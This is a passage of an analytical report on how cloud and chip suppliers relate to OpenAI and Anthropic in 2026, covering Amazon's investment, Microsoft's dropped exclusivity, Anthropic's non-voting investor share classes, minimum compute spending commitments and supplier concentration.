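On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in it, the largest part of a funding round that also included $30 billion each from SoftBank and Nvidia. In a separate contract, OpenAI expanded its existing $38 billion agreement with Amazon's cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS), by $100 billion over eight years. The expansion includes about two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Amazon expects use of this capacity to start increasing in 2027. In total, OpenAI promised AWS $138 billion, nearly three times Amazon's investment.

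Amazon had to invest only $15 billion at the outset. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists the conditions for the other $35 billion. Amazon could buy the remaining shares whenever it chose, and had to buy all of them once OpenAI met certain milestones or listed on a US stock exchange. The obligation would lapse if Amazon had not invested the full amount by the end of 2028. Amazon blacked out the milestones in the published contract. Some reporters guessed that one of them was AGI, but Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer making deals that stop when AGI arrives.

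Because the share price was fixed, these terms worked partly as an option for Amazon. If OpenAI's shares doubled in price by 2028, Amazon could still buy $70 billion worth of shares for $35 billion. If OpenAI missed the milestones and never listed, Amazon would not have to invest the $35 billion.

Amazon paid early. *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the last $21.3 billion after June, although OpenAI had not listed. Amazon did not say whether OpenAI had met a milestone. A milestone would have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, so it probably chose to pay at least the first instalment. *Sam Altman's OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO, Eyes $850+ Billion Valuation* (Richmond, 2026) puts OpenAI's value after the round at roughly $850 billion, so $50 billion bought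 Amazon just under 6% of the company.

The products in the deal caused the conflict with Microsoft. AWS became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents, while several of Microsoft's exclusive rights were still in force. OpenAI and Amazon also agreed to develop a "Stateful Runtime Environment" for Bedrock, the service through which AWS sells AI models, and Amazon got customised OpenAI models for its own applications.

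GeekWire found that Amazon's $35 billion commitment would end if the agreement to develop the joint products ended. The conditions that would end the agreement are not public, but a court order against the products might have cost OpenAI much more than the lost sales.

### The argument about memory

OpenAI's case depended on the distinction between stateless and stateful services. Suppose an insurance company uses an AI agent to handle a claim over three days. With a stateless API, the insurer's software has to store the claim's history and resend it with every request, because the connection ends after each answer. In a stateful environment, Amazon's service would store the history, along with the agent's tools and permissions, and the insurer would send only what is new.

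According to TechSpot, OpenAI argued that Microsoft's exclusivity covered only stateless access, and that OpenAI could build products with other companies if those products were not primarily APIs. Microsoft replied that nobody could build such a working system without relying on stateless calls.

Microsoft's reply is convincing as a description of the technology. A language model computes each answer from the text it receives, and its "memory" is separate software that stores earlier text and feeds it back in. Microsoft could also point to its joint statement with OpenAI, issued on the day of the Amazon deal, that any stateless API calls resulting from a collaboration with Amazon would run on Azure. But Axios' *Amazon's OpenAI deal aims to leapfrog Microsoft* (2026) reports that when companies bought Frontier from Amazon, the models would run on Bedrock.

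The legal question was harder, because a call that one part of a product makes to another is not obviously an API that OpenAI sells to customers, which is what the exclusivity protected. The joint statement also hurt Microsoft's case by saying that partnerships like Amazon's "were always contemplated under our agreements". Microsoft itself reportedly saw a breach of the "spirit, if not the letter" of the contract (*Microsoft Weighs Legal Action as OpenAI Deepens AWS Partnership*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). Without the full contracts, it is impossible to say who would have won.

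The dispute became public on 18 March, when the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against Amazon and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026). A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the paper, "We will sue them if they breach it," as quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* (2026). Publicly, Microsoft said only that it was confident OpenAI understood its legal obligations. The companies were still in talks when the threat was reported, and BTW Media found no record of a lawsuit.

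Meanwhile, OpenAI was telling its staff that exclusivity had lost it customers. Its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote in an internal memo that the Microsoft partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", which she said was Bedrock for many of them. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) published the memo's contents on 13 April.

### The April settlement

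Two weeks later, Microsoft gave up the rights in dispute. The amendment of 27 April lets OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud and license its technology to others. In exchange, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resells.

That may have been a good deal for Microsoft. Suppose that $100 of OpenAI model sales on Azure costs Microsoft $50 to serve (an invented figure). Before April, Microsoft also paid OpenAI $20 and kept $30. Now it keeps $50, so it could lose 40% of those sales to Amazon and still make as much profit on them as before. Microsoft also earns money on the sales Amazon wins, because OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are based partly on revenue from other clouds, at least until the payments reach their cap.

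Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud, so Microsoft was partly giving official permission for what OpenAI was already doing. The amendment removed the public basis of the dispute with Amazon, though BTW Media cautions that a short announcement cannot prove the companies settled every private disagreement.

*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026), published on 28 July, is almost certainly a late report of the April deal rather than news of another amendment. It says the companies revised their partnership "again", but every term it describes was already in April's announcement.

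### What Microsoft keeps

Microsoft still has five claims on OpenAI's business:

- OpenAI's products come out first on Azure, "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, Microsoft loses its priority only if it is both unable and unwilling, although Foley takes either to be enough. The companies did not announce a minimum head start, so a few hours might satisfy the clause.
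- It keeps its licence to OpenAI's technology, though not to OpenAI's consumer hardware. BCLP's *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, contrasts this with Amazon's position at Anthropic, where Amazon has no comparable rights to the technology.
- It still receives its capped share of OpenAI's revenue.
- It has the order for $250 billion of Azure services.
- It is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders.

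The size of the shareholding takes some working out. In October 2025, Microsoft put it at roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, and said it would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds. Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026 still gives 27% and $135 billion, according to the Polish technology site CentrumXP. That pairing appears to be the October figure carried forward. Since then, investors have agreed to pay $122 billion for new shares in a company that they valued at $730 billion before their money arrived. If Microsoft bought none of the new shares, its part fell to

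27% × 730 / (730 + 122) ≈ 23%

which agrees with Siegler's estimate. Microsoft had an option to join the round, GeekWire noted in February. It seems not to have used it, because the annual report puts its total funding commitment to OpenAI at $13 billion, the same as three months earlier, with $11.9 billion of that already paid. At the price of the February round, 23% of OpenAI was worth about $197 billion. So Microsoft's stake became smaller as a percentage and considerably more valuable.

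### Why did Microsoft give way?

One explanation, which fits the changes of 2025 well, is that Microsoft could not supply enough compute. In January 2025, heise online's *OpenAI may now also use cloud providers other than Microsoft* noted that Altman had complained several times about a lack of computing capacity. In October, Microsoft reported that demand for AI services on Azure again exceeded supply, according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call. A supplier that cannot build everything its customer wants loses little by moving from exclusivity to a right of first refusal, because it gives up only orders it could not or would not fill.

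A capacity shortage explains the events of April 2026 much less well. If Azure had simply been full, Microsoft should have welcomed Amazon taking some of the traffic, but it indicated that it might sue. Even in 2025, Microsoft was not trying to get rid of OpenAI as a customer, since it asked for another $250 billion of orders.

The other explanation is that Microsoft came to prefer gains on its shares to control over OpenAI's business. Microsoft owns 23% of OpenAI, so its stake gains $23 billion for every $100 billion added to OpenAI's value, and OpenAI is presumably worth more if it can sell to Amazon's customers. Microsoft also has to record its share of OpenAI's losses, which led to a $4.1 billion charge in the quarter to September 2025. But over the nine months to March 2026, it recorded a net gain of $5.9 billion on the investment, according to a commentary on Bubbles. Most of this gain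 came from the October restructuring, which reduced Microsoft's percentage but raised the value of its remaining stake.

That gain is weak evidence of a motive. It was not cash, and it came before Microsoft gave up its exclusive sales rights. A company that cared mainly about equity would probably also have bought shares in February, when it had the chance. The contracts with OpenAI were bringing in revenue at a rate of $40 billion a year, although Microsoft does not publish how much of that is profit.

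The record fits a simpler account, in which Microsoft traded rights that were becoming hard to use for money it could more easily count on. By October 2025, OpenAI wanted more capacity than Microsoft was able or willing to build, so Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which was losing value, in exchange for a huge order. By April 2026, Microsoft's exclusive sales rights depended on a disputed definition and might have taken years in court to enforce. It exchanged them for lower costs and payments with a fixed end date. No internal documents on either decision are public, so this is an inference from the terms. Microsoft also had less need to keep OpenAI to itself by then, because it had invested $5 billion in Anthropic and was adding Claude to parts of Copilot.

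## What do Amazon and Google get from their stakes in Anthropic?

Amazon and Google together owned 28% of Anthropic when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, but neither has an ordinary shareholder's vote. Their shares are worth several times what they paid. Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $231 billion on their clouds, and both companies take a fee when their cloud customers buy Claude. Microsoft's influence over OpenAI came largely from exclusive rights, whereas Amazon and Google influence Anthropic mainly through financing terms, spending commitments and sales. These would work in much the same way if Amazon's and Google's shares had votes.

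### What the shares are worth

Lichtenberg calculates from the final prospectus that, at the listing price of $83, Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were worth about $161 billion and Google's 1.77 billion about $147 billion. By then, Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion. Google, unlike Amazon, also bought another $10 billion of shares at the listing, as part of a $26.0 billion private placement to selected companies alongside the public offering. According to Anthropic (2026), the other buyers were Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, the memory-chip maker Micron and TSMC Partners, part of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC.

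Amazon also holds convertible notes that are not counted in its 14.6% stake. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts the notes still outstanding in the October filing at $6.2 billion. They pay no interest but can convert into shares. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' own filings, found that Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion on 30 September, or $79.44 for each share they could become. That implies about 1.84 billion shares, for which Amazon paid roughly $3.40 each.

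Anthropic valued the same notes on the same day at $130.5 billion. Some gap was to be expected, because both companies had to estimate the share price before there was a public one, and a borrower's figure also reflects its own credit risk. But the $15.7 billion difference is nearly as large as everything Amazon has invested. Amazon's other shares had the opposite problem, as it carried them at about $56 each, close to the price in Anthropic's last private funding round. If the share price stays near $83, Amazon will have a further gain of about $44 billion to report on those shares.

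Most of Amazon's notes did not convert at the listing because Amazon may convert them only while it owns 12% of Anthropic or less, and it chose not to waive that cap. Full conversion would have given Amazon about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of the company. The extra shares would have been worth about $128 billion at the listing price.

Amazon's 14.6% stake appears to exceed the 12% cap, probably because the cap is based on a broader count of shares. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the roughly 13.3 billion outstanding, but 12% of about 16.2 billion. Options and share awards promised to employees could account for the difference. Fortune's $1.5 trillion valuation of the whole company also suggests a broader count, since at $83 a share it implies about 18 billion shares.

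Google has a similar cap of 14.99%. Each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps would not stop Amazon or Google from taking a larger stake. They may benefit the investors more than they protect Anthropic. Amazon can keep its ownership low enough to attract less attention from regulators while its notes rise in value along with the shares. If it sells some shares, it should also have room under the cap to convert more notes.

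### Five classes of stock

Anthropic listed with five classes of common stock, and only Class A went on sale to the public. The table is based on Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of the prospectus it filed two days before trading began.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
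| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes, the same as Class A |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust are supposed to know about subjects like AI safety and national security. The founders can elect the directors the trust does not choose, because 50.1% is enough to win any general vote. A pension fund that buys Class A shares can vote for a different director but cannot get one elected if the founders object.

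The founders have more power than the trust's board majority suggests. Mowshowitz reads the filing as meaning that they will largely run Anthropic for as long as they stay, and that they can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The trust would take over once enough founders had left. Amazon and Google have no part in overruling the trust or in the transfer of control to it.

### What Amazon and Google cannot vote on

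Owners of Class N shares have no vote on any director, whether elected by the trust or by the general vote. They also have no vote on other matters that Anthropic puts to its shareholders generally. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, those matters normally include a merger, a sale of nearly all assets, dissolution and most charter changes. If Microsoft offered to buy Anthropic, for example, the board and the founders could accept without a vote by Amazon or Google.

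The exception for votes "required by law" is narrow and mainly covers charter changes that would harm Class N in particular. If Anthropic proposed to halve the dividends on Class N shares but not on Class A shares, Delaware law would generally give Class N holders a separate vote, and they could block the change. This right protects the value of their investment but gives them no control over how Anthropic runs its business.

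Shareholders of any class rarely vote on the most important decisions in AI, such as which models to train, when to release them, what to charge and whose chips to use. Directors and managers make those decisions, and a large shareholder usually influences them by getting someone onto the board. Google could not do that at Anthropic. Earlier filings reported by Data Center Dynamics showed that it had no board seats and no right to send an observer, a right Microsoft held for a time at OpenAI.

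Amazon and Google gave up little by accepting shares without votes. Suppose each Class N share had one vote, like Class A. The founders' share would still have 50.1% of the total, and everyone else would divide the remaining 49.9% in proportion to their shares. Amazon would have

14.6% × 49.9% ≈ 7.3%

of the general vote, and Google about 6.7%. Together they would have 14% against the founders' 50.1%. So what keeps Anthropic out of its investors' hands is mostly the founders' share, with the trust's right to appoint directors as a second barrier. Class N's lack of votes would matter much more if the founders' share ever lost its power, because Amazon and Google would otherwise be among the largest voters.

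A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon can therefore sell its stake on the open market without accepting a lower price for nonvoting shares.

Cape Fear Advisors point out that because Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock, Anthropic's dealings with them fall outside the sections of its prospectus on principal shareholders and related parties, which companies define by voting shares. Anthropic describes those dealings elsewhere in the document. Google's parent, Alphabet, does not name Anthropic anywhere in its 2026 filings and refers only to "a private company".

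### Money released in stages

Google and Amazon have each offered Anthropic more money, subject to conditions. Under an agreement signed in March 2026, Google bought about $10.0 billion of non-voting preferred shares and promised more on request. In April, Fortune reported that the conditional part was $30 billion. The October filing showed up to $20 billion available until December 2030, and Google's purchase at the listing then reduced that to $10 billion, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). In effect, Google paid half of the remaining money early and without the original conditions.

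Some of those conditions concern Anthropic's compute agreements with other companies. The others are targets for Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer the money tied to them. Anthropic says it has always exceeded such targets. But a revenue target makes the money hardest to get when sales disappoint, which is when Anthropic would most need it.

Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of Anthropic's preferred shares under an agreement signed in April. It offered to invest up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones under the two companies' commercial contracts. After the listing, Amazon receives shares for each step up to its ownership cap and interest-free notes for anything above it. Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out the capacity figures in the published contracts, along with Google's revenue targets.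 Without the capacity figures, it is hard to tell how much of the timing Amazon controls. If the milestones count only capacity that Amazon has delivered, a delay in its own construction would also delay its investment.

These conditions might have affected Anthropic's plans before the listing, but they matter much less now. At the end of September Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Sean, and it expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and private placement after costs. The $25 billion still on offer from Google and Amazon is about a tenth of the two combined, so Anthropic could refuse all of it to avoid an unwelcome condition. Its position would be weaker if it had spent most of its cash and its share price had collapsed, because it would then have few other sources of money.

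If Amazon's notes fall due without having converted, Amazon can also choose to be repaid in cash or to deduct the debt from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements (a set-off). For example, if Amazon were due $2 billion on its notes and owed Anthropic $3 billion under those agreements, it could pay Anthropic $1 billion and consider the loan repaid. This right would matter mainly in a crisis such as bankruptcy, when a set-off would be much better for Amazon than waiting alongside other lenders for whatever money was left.

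At today's share price, Amazon would gain more by converting to shares than by asking for repayment. It paid roughly $3.40 for the right to each share, so this will remain true unless Anthropic's shares lose about 96% of their listing value. The set-off protects Amazon if Anthropic collapses, but gives it almost no leverage while Anthropic is healthy.

### Spending that Anthropic cannot avoid

Anthropic's minimum spending commitments are a much stronger tie. It must spend at least about $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110.0 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. The Google minimum was about $114.5 billion in the October filing and rose in an amendment in early November.

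If Anthropic buys less than the minimum, it pays the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. Anthropic can end either agreement only if the supplier seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach.

Anthropic's minimum payments average about $16.5 billion a year to Google and $11.0 billion a year to Amazon over the contracts. Together they would take about 40% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its pace in the third quarter of 2026, when revenue was $17.0 billion according to the amended filing, or $68 billion a year. Google's minimum equals about 4% of Alphabet's revenue, and Amazon's equals about 1.5% of Amazon's revenue. The payments matter more to Amazon's cloud business, where Anthropic accounts for about 19% of contracted future sales.

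If Anthropic's revenue tripled, the two minimum commitments would take less than 14% of it, and Anthropic would probably be buying more than the minimum anyway. The commitments would do most harm if revenue stalled, because Anthropic would have to cut research, staff or other purchases before it could reduce its payments to Google and Amazon. Even without a crisis, they weaken its bargaining position, because it can't credibly threaten to leave when it has committed to paying one company for seven years and the other for ten.

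In return, Anthropic gets capacity reserved in advance, which is valuable when compute is scarce. It has also benefited financially so far from committing to buy capacity early. In the first half of 2025, it spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure. A year later, these costs were 55% of revenue, which Anthropic attributes to sales growing faster than the cost of capacity it had already agreed to buy.

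Google is likely to receive more than its minimum. Anthropic has agreed to buy additional computing on Google's chips from Google and other suppliers, for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. Anthropic leaves this estimate out of its table of contractual obligations because the amount depends on delivery, prices and other conditions. It also has large supply contracts with Microsoft, SpaceXAI and Broadcom.

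### Selling Claude through a competitor's shop

Many companies buy Claude through the cloud account they already have. In the first nine months of 2026, sales through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft supplied about 44% of Anthropic's revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the prospectus's earlier figures as 11% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. The 44% share was down slightly from 48% in the same nine months of 2025, so Anthropic's direct sales have been growing slightly faster than its marketplace sales. Marketplace sales still rose sharply, to about $14.6 billion for the nine months.

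The cloud company bills the customer, deducts its fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. A bank that already uses Amazon's cloud avoids adding a new supplier and a separate bill. Anthropic gets customers it might not have reached on its own, but their accounts are with Amazon.

Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that the fees cloud providers keep on Anthropic's marketplace sales rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, so the total was at least that much. Anthropic's revenue for the half was $16.3 billion. If 44% of that, or $7.2 billion, came through the marketplaces, and Anthropic counts revenue before fees, the cloud providers kept more than a third of the marketplace revenue. That is far more than a payment company would charge for handling a bill, so the fees probably cover other services too, perhaps including some of the computing.

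The fee also changes what a cloud provider gains by competing with Claude. In the earlier example, a customer would pay $300 million for AI, and the provider owned 15% of the developer and rented it compute. The provider gained $127.5 million more by winning the customer for its own model than by losing the customer to the developer. Now suppose the customer would buy the developer's model through the provider's marketplace, where the provider charges a 20% fee.

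| $ million | The provider's own model wins | The developer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on the provider's own model | 200 | 0 |
| Marketplace fee | 0 | 60 |
| Profit on renting compute to the developer | 0 | 50 |
| 15% of the developer's profit of $90 million | 0 | 13.5 |
| The provider's total | 200 | 123.5 |

The difference is now only $76.5 million. The provider still prefers to sell its own model, but it has much less reason to cut its price or spend heavily to win the sale. The effect is smaller if part of the fee pays for computing. This is partly good for Anthropic, because a cloud company that earns well from Claude is less likely to try to drive Anthropic out of the market. Customers may be worse off, because the provider competes less hard for their business.

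Amazon and Google also learn what their customers pay for Claude. Anthropic says the marketplaces give them "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate." If Anthropic offers an insurer a discount for buying Claude through Google Cloud, Google can see the discount and offer its own Gemini model for slightly less. Anthropic has no comparable information about Gemini's prices. Google cannot see what the insurer would have paid through Amazon or directly to Anthropic, but 44% of Anthropic's revenue passes through three marketplaces, so the cloud providers should have a good idea of its usual prices.

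### How free does this leave Anthropic?

Anthropic says in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". It also warns that the cloud companies may use what they learn about its operations to improve their competing products. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such investments as FTC chair, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

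A prospectus is supposed to list what might go wrong, and shareholders can sue a company that leaves out a risk. The warnings are therefore weak evidence that Amazon or Google has harmed Anthropic or intends to. But the contracts, fees and competing products behind the warnings do exist.

Anthropic's governance strongly supports the case that it is independent of its investors. Amazon and Google cannot remove its chief executive, block a model or force a sale, and could not do so even if they had votes. Amazon has no general licence to Anthropic's technology like the one Microsoft has to OpenAI's. The two investors are also rivals. If Google tried to impose bad terms, Amazon would have a reason to help Anthropic resist, because its own stake and cloud sales would be at risk.

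Both investors would also lose money by damaging Anthropic. With the notes counted as converted, a 10% fall from the listing price would cost Amazon about $29 billion, more than it has invested, and Google about $15 billion. These would be paper losses, but they are large enough to make a senior executive hesitate to deprive Anthropic of chips to win a few customers.

That restraint is probably weaker at Google. Gemini is one of Claude's main competitors, and Google sells it to many of the same businesses. Google receives all the profit when a customer chooses Gemini, but when the customer chooses Claude, it receives only 13.4% of Anthropic's profit plus what it earns from fees and computing. If Google's managers came to see AI models as essential to the company's future, they might accept a $15 billion loss on the Anthropic shares to keep Gemini ahead.

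Amazon also owns part of OpenAI. Its percentage stake in Anthropic is more than twice as large, so as a shareholder it gains more from an extra dollar of profit at Anthropic than at OpenAI. But OpenAI has made the larger spending commitment to Amazon's cloud. It is therefore unclear which developer Amazon would favour if both wanted the same new data centre.

As Lichtenberg notes, Microsoft bought a non-voting stake in its competitor Apple in 1997, when Apple was in serious trouble. Apple later became one of Microsoft's strongest rivals, which supports the view that a company can stay independent of shareholders who have no votes. But Apple did not have to rent from Microsoft the equipment it needed to make its products, or sell nearly half of them through Microsoft, as Anthropic does with Amazon and Google. Anthropic would still owe Amazon and Google the rest of the $231 billion if they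 sold all their shares.

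## Does buying from several suppliers make a developer independent?

By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each had large compute contracts with at least five companies, and neither had promised exclusivity to any of them. Having several suppliers protects a developer if it could lose any one of them and keep working. It is not clear that either developer could, mainly because there is so little spare capacity to move to.

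### What OpenAI has signed

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so the figures come from its suppliers' filings and company announcements. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally by an investor newsletter, puts OpenAI's signed compute contracts at $730.4 billion. Oracle has about $300 billion of that, all through Stargate. Microsoft has $250 billion and Amazon about $138 billion. CoreWeave and Cerebras, a chip maker that also rents out computing on its own machines, share the other $42.4 billion.

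Those amounts make up the entire total, so it includes nothing for OpenAI's deal with Google Cloud. It also excludes data-centre leases. AIStockWire lists these separately because tenants often resell leased space as cloud compute, and including both could count the same money twice.

OpenAI's suppliers have shares of 41%, 34%, 19% and 6%, so its effective number of suppliers is about 3.1, up from 1 when Microsoft was the exclusive supplier. The largest supplier, Oracle, does not build frontier models, which removes one obvious conflict of interest. But Microsoft and Amazon do build them, and together they account for about 53% of the total.

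Little is known about how firmly these contracts bind OpenAI. It can cancel parts of the CoreWeave and Cerebras contracts, but no public document shows whether it can cancel the contracts for the other $688 billion. The Amazon expansion runs for eight years, while the Azure purchases have no published schedule.

### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic's filings give much more detail. The table shows its four largest direct compute contracts, as Sean and Zinner describe them.

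| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Anthropic, if Google seriously breaches it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Anthropic, if Amazon seriously breaches it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mid-2033 | Anthropic, if Microsoft seriously breaches it, or for any part that Microsoft has not delivered |
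| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

All four suppliers compete with Anthropic. SpaceXAI is the AI arm of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and it makes the Grok models.

The Microsoft contract grew out of the 2025 deal for up to a gigawatt of Azure capacity. Payments began in November 2026 and average about $6.7 billion a year. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the Nvidia capacity it rents from other companies was running late. Anthropic does not have to pay for capacity Microsoft fails to deliver, but a shortfall would still leave it with less compute for training models.

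Broadcom leases TPUs, chips designed by Google, to an Anthropic subsidiary, which lets Anthropic use Google's hardware without renting it from Google's cloud. Anthropic can pay the quarterly rent with its $42 billion of Broadcom notes. Rijo reports that Anthropic can never draw the notes as cash, and that the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% on notes issued during a "Breach Period", as defined in the agreement. If $1 billion of rent stayed unpaid for five years, Anthropic would owe about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one. The leases therefore save cash now but add to the debts Anthropic would have to meet in a bad year.

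Outside lenders are involved too. In June 2026, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a debt deal of roughly $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging. A company set up for the purpose would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, and Broadcom would cover part of the lenders' loss if the used chips were worth too little. At the time, there was no confirmation that the deal had closed.

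The smaller suppliers include Nscale and Lambda, two young cloud companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put their contracts at up to $86 billion, based on the draft prospectus. Akamai, an older company that delivers web traffic, has a contract worth about $11.6 billion over seven years. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists conditions on several of these contracts. Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing, and $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its facility. AMD's commitment also depends on pricing and financing terms.

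Anthropic had about $895 billion of commitments in total in early November. About $214 billion of that can still be terminated or depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing or permits. A start-up that has a contract but has yet to raise the money for its data centre counts as a supplier, though it might never provide any compute.

Anthropic is also setting up data centres for its own use, under the name Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power, then build and run the sites, which Anthropic leases. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. These leases should reduce Anthropic's dependence on its competitors' clouds, although it will still need chips from the same few designers.

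### How many suppliers is that?

The effective number from the first section works for suppliers as well as competitors. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $276.2 billion, with shares of 43.9%, 39.8% and 16.3%:

1 / (0.439² + 0.398² + 0.163²) ≈ 2.6

Adding SpaceXAI's $120.5 billion changes the shares to 30.6%, 27.7%, 11.3% and 30.4% and raises the effective number to 3.6, as if SpaceXAI were a complete extra supplier. But the $120.5 billion is a ceiling, while the other three amounts are minimums. If either side gave notice on both agreements as soon as it could, Anthropic would pay SpaceXAI between $12 billion and $19 billion from December 2026 on, at the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month. Using $15 billion, which is within that range, instead of the ceiling gives an effective number of 2.9.

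Contract totals also don't show how quickly the money is spent. SpaceXAI's fee is about $37 billion a year, while the three clouds' minimums together average about $34 billion.

| What the calculation counts | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft | 2.6 |
| The same, plus SpaceXAI's ceiling | 3.6 |
| The same, plus only what SpaceXAI would get before the earliest exit | 2.9 |
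| All four, by average yearly payment | 2.8 |
| All four, grouped by chip family | 2.9 |

The yearly figures overstate SpaceXAI's share if Anthropic buys more than the minimum from the three clouds, which it probably will. But Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 also suggest that SpaceXAI's share is large. Short-term compute cost Anthropic $5.0 billion, about half of its $9.9 billion compute and infrastructure bill. Anthropic does not name the seller, but Cape Fear Advisors point out that SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, also paid SpaceX about $5.0 billion that quarter.

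The last row of the table treats the Google contract as TPUs, the Amazon contract as Amazon's Trainium chips, and the Microsoft and SpaceXAI contracts as Nvidia chips. This is a simplification, since the big clouds rent out more than one kind of chip. A flaw in a new Nvidia chip could delay Microsoft and SpaceXAI at the same time. At the manufacturing level, the number of independent suppliers is close to one, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the main processors for all three chip families. A stoppage at TSMC would hurt every frontier developer, so this dependence gives no single cloud provider power over Anthropic, but buying from more clouds wouldn't protect Anthropic from a stoppage either.

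The suppliers also overlap. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google rents capacity from SpaceX for $920 million a month and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. Some of what Google can offer its customers may therefore depend on SpaceX, the same supplier Anthropic is trying to use to reduce its dependence on Google.

### Who has spare capacity?

The effective number ignores whether the remaining suppliers could make up for a lost one. Regulators of electricity markets have a measure for this, the residual supply index, because electricity, like an hour of computing time, is hard to store for later:

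residual supply index = (total capacity − one supplier's capacity) / demand

If the result is below one, that supplier is "pivotal", meaning the others can't meet demand without it. For a developer that needs 100 units of compute and has four suppliers with 25 units each, the index is 75 / 100 = 0.75 for each supplier, so losing any one would cause a shortage. If each had 35 units, the index would be 105 / 100 = 1.05 and the developer could lose any one of them, though the effective number is four in both cases.

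Nobody publishes how much frontier-grade capacity is free, but several signs suggest there is very little. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that the company had planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year but had seen them grow at an 80-fold yearly rate in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had to limit how much its customers could use Claude. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX's lawyers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in June that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers given the shortage". Even Google, itself a cloud provider, is renting capacity from SpaceX.

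SpaceXAI is therefore probably pivotal for Anthropic in early 2027. Anthropic says it will use Anthropic Direct to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, but SpaceXAI's compute could be gone by the end of May, before much of Anthropic's future supply arrives. Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of the $214 billion in conditional or terminable commitments by the end of September 2027.

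Anthropic could have avoided some of this risk by signing longer contracts earlier, but it would have had to predict its growth even further ahead. Its minimum commitments to the three clouds already equal half of its revenue at the third-quarter pace, and it cannot move that money to a cheaper supplier before 2033.

The flexibility of short-term compute is also expensive. Anthropic says this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts and caused most of the fall in its adjusted operating margin from 19% to 15% in one quarter.

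### Moving between chips

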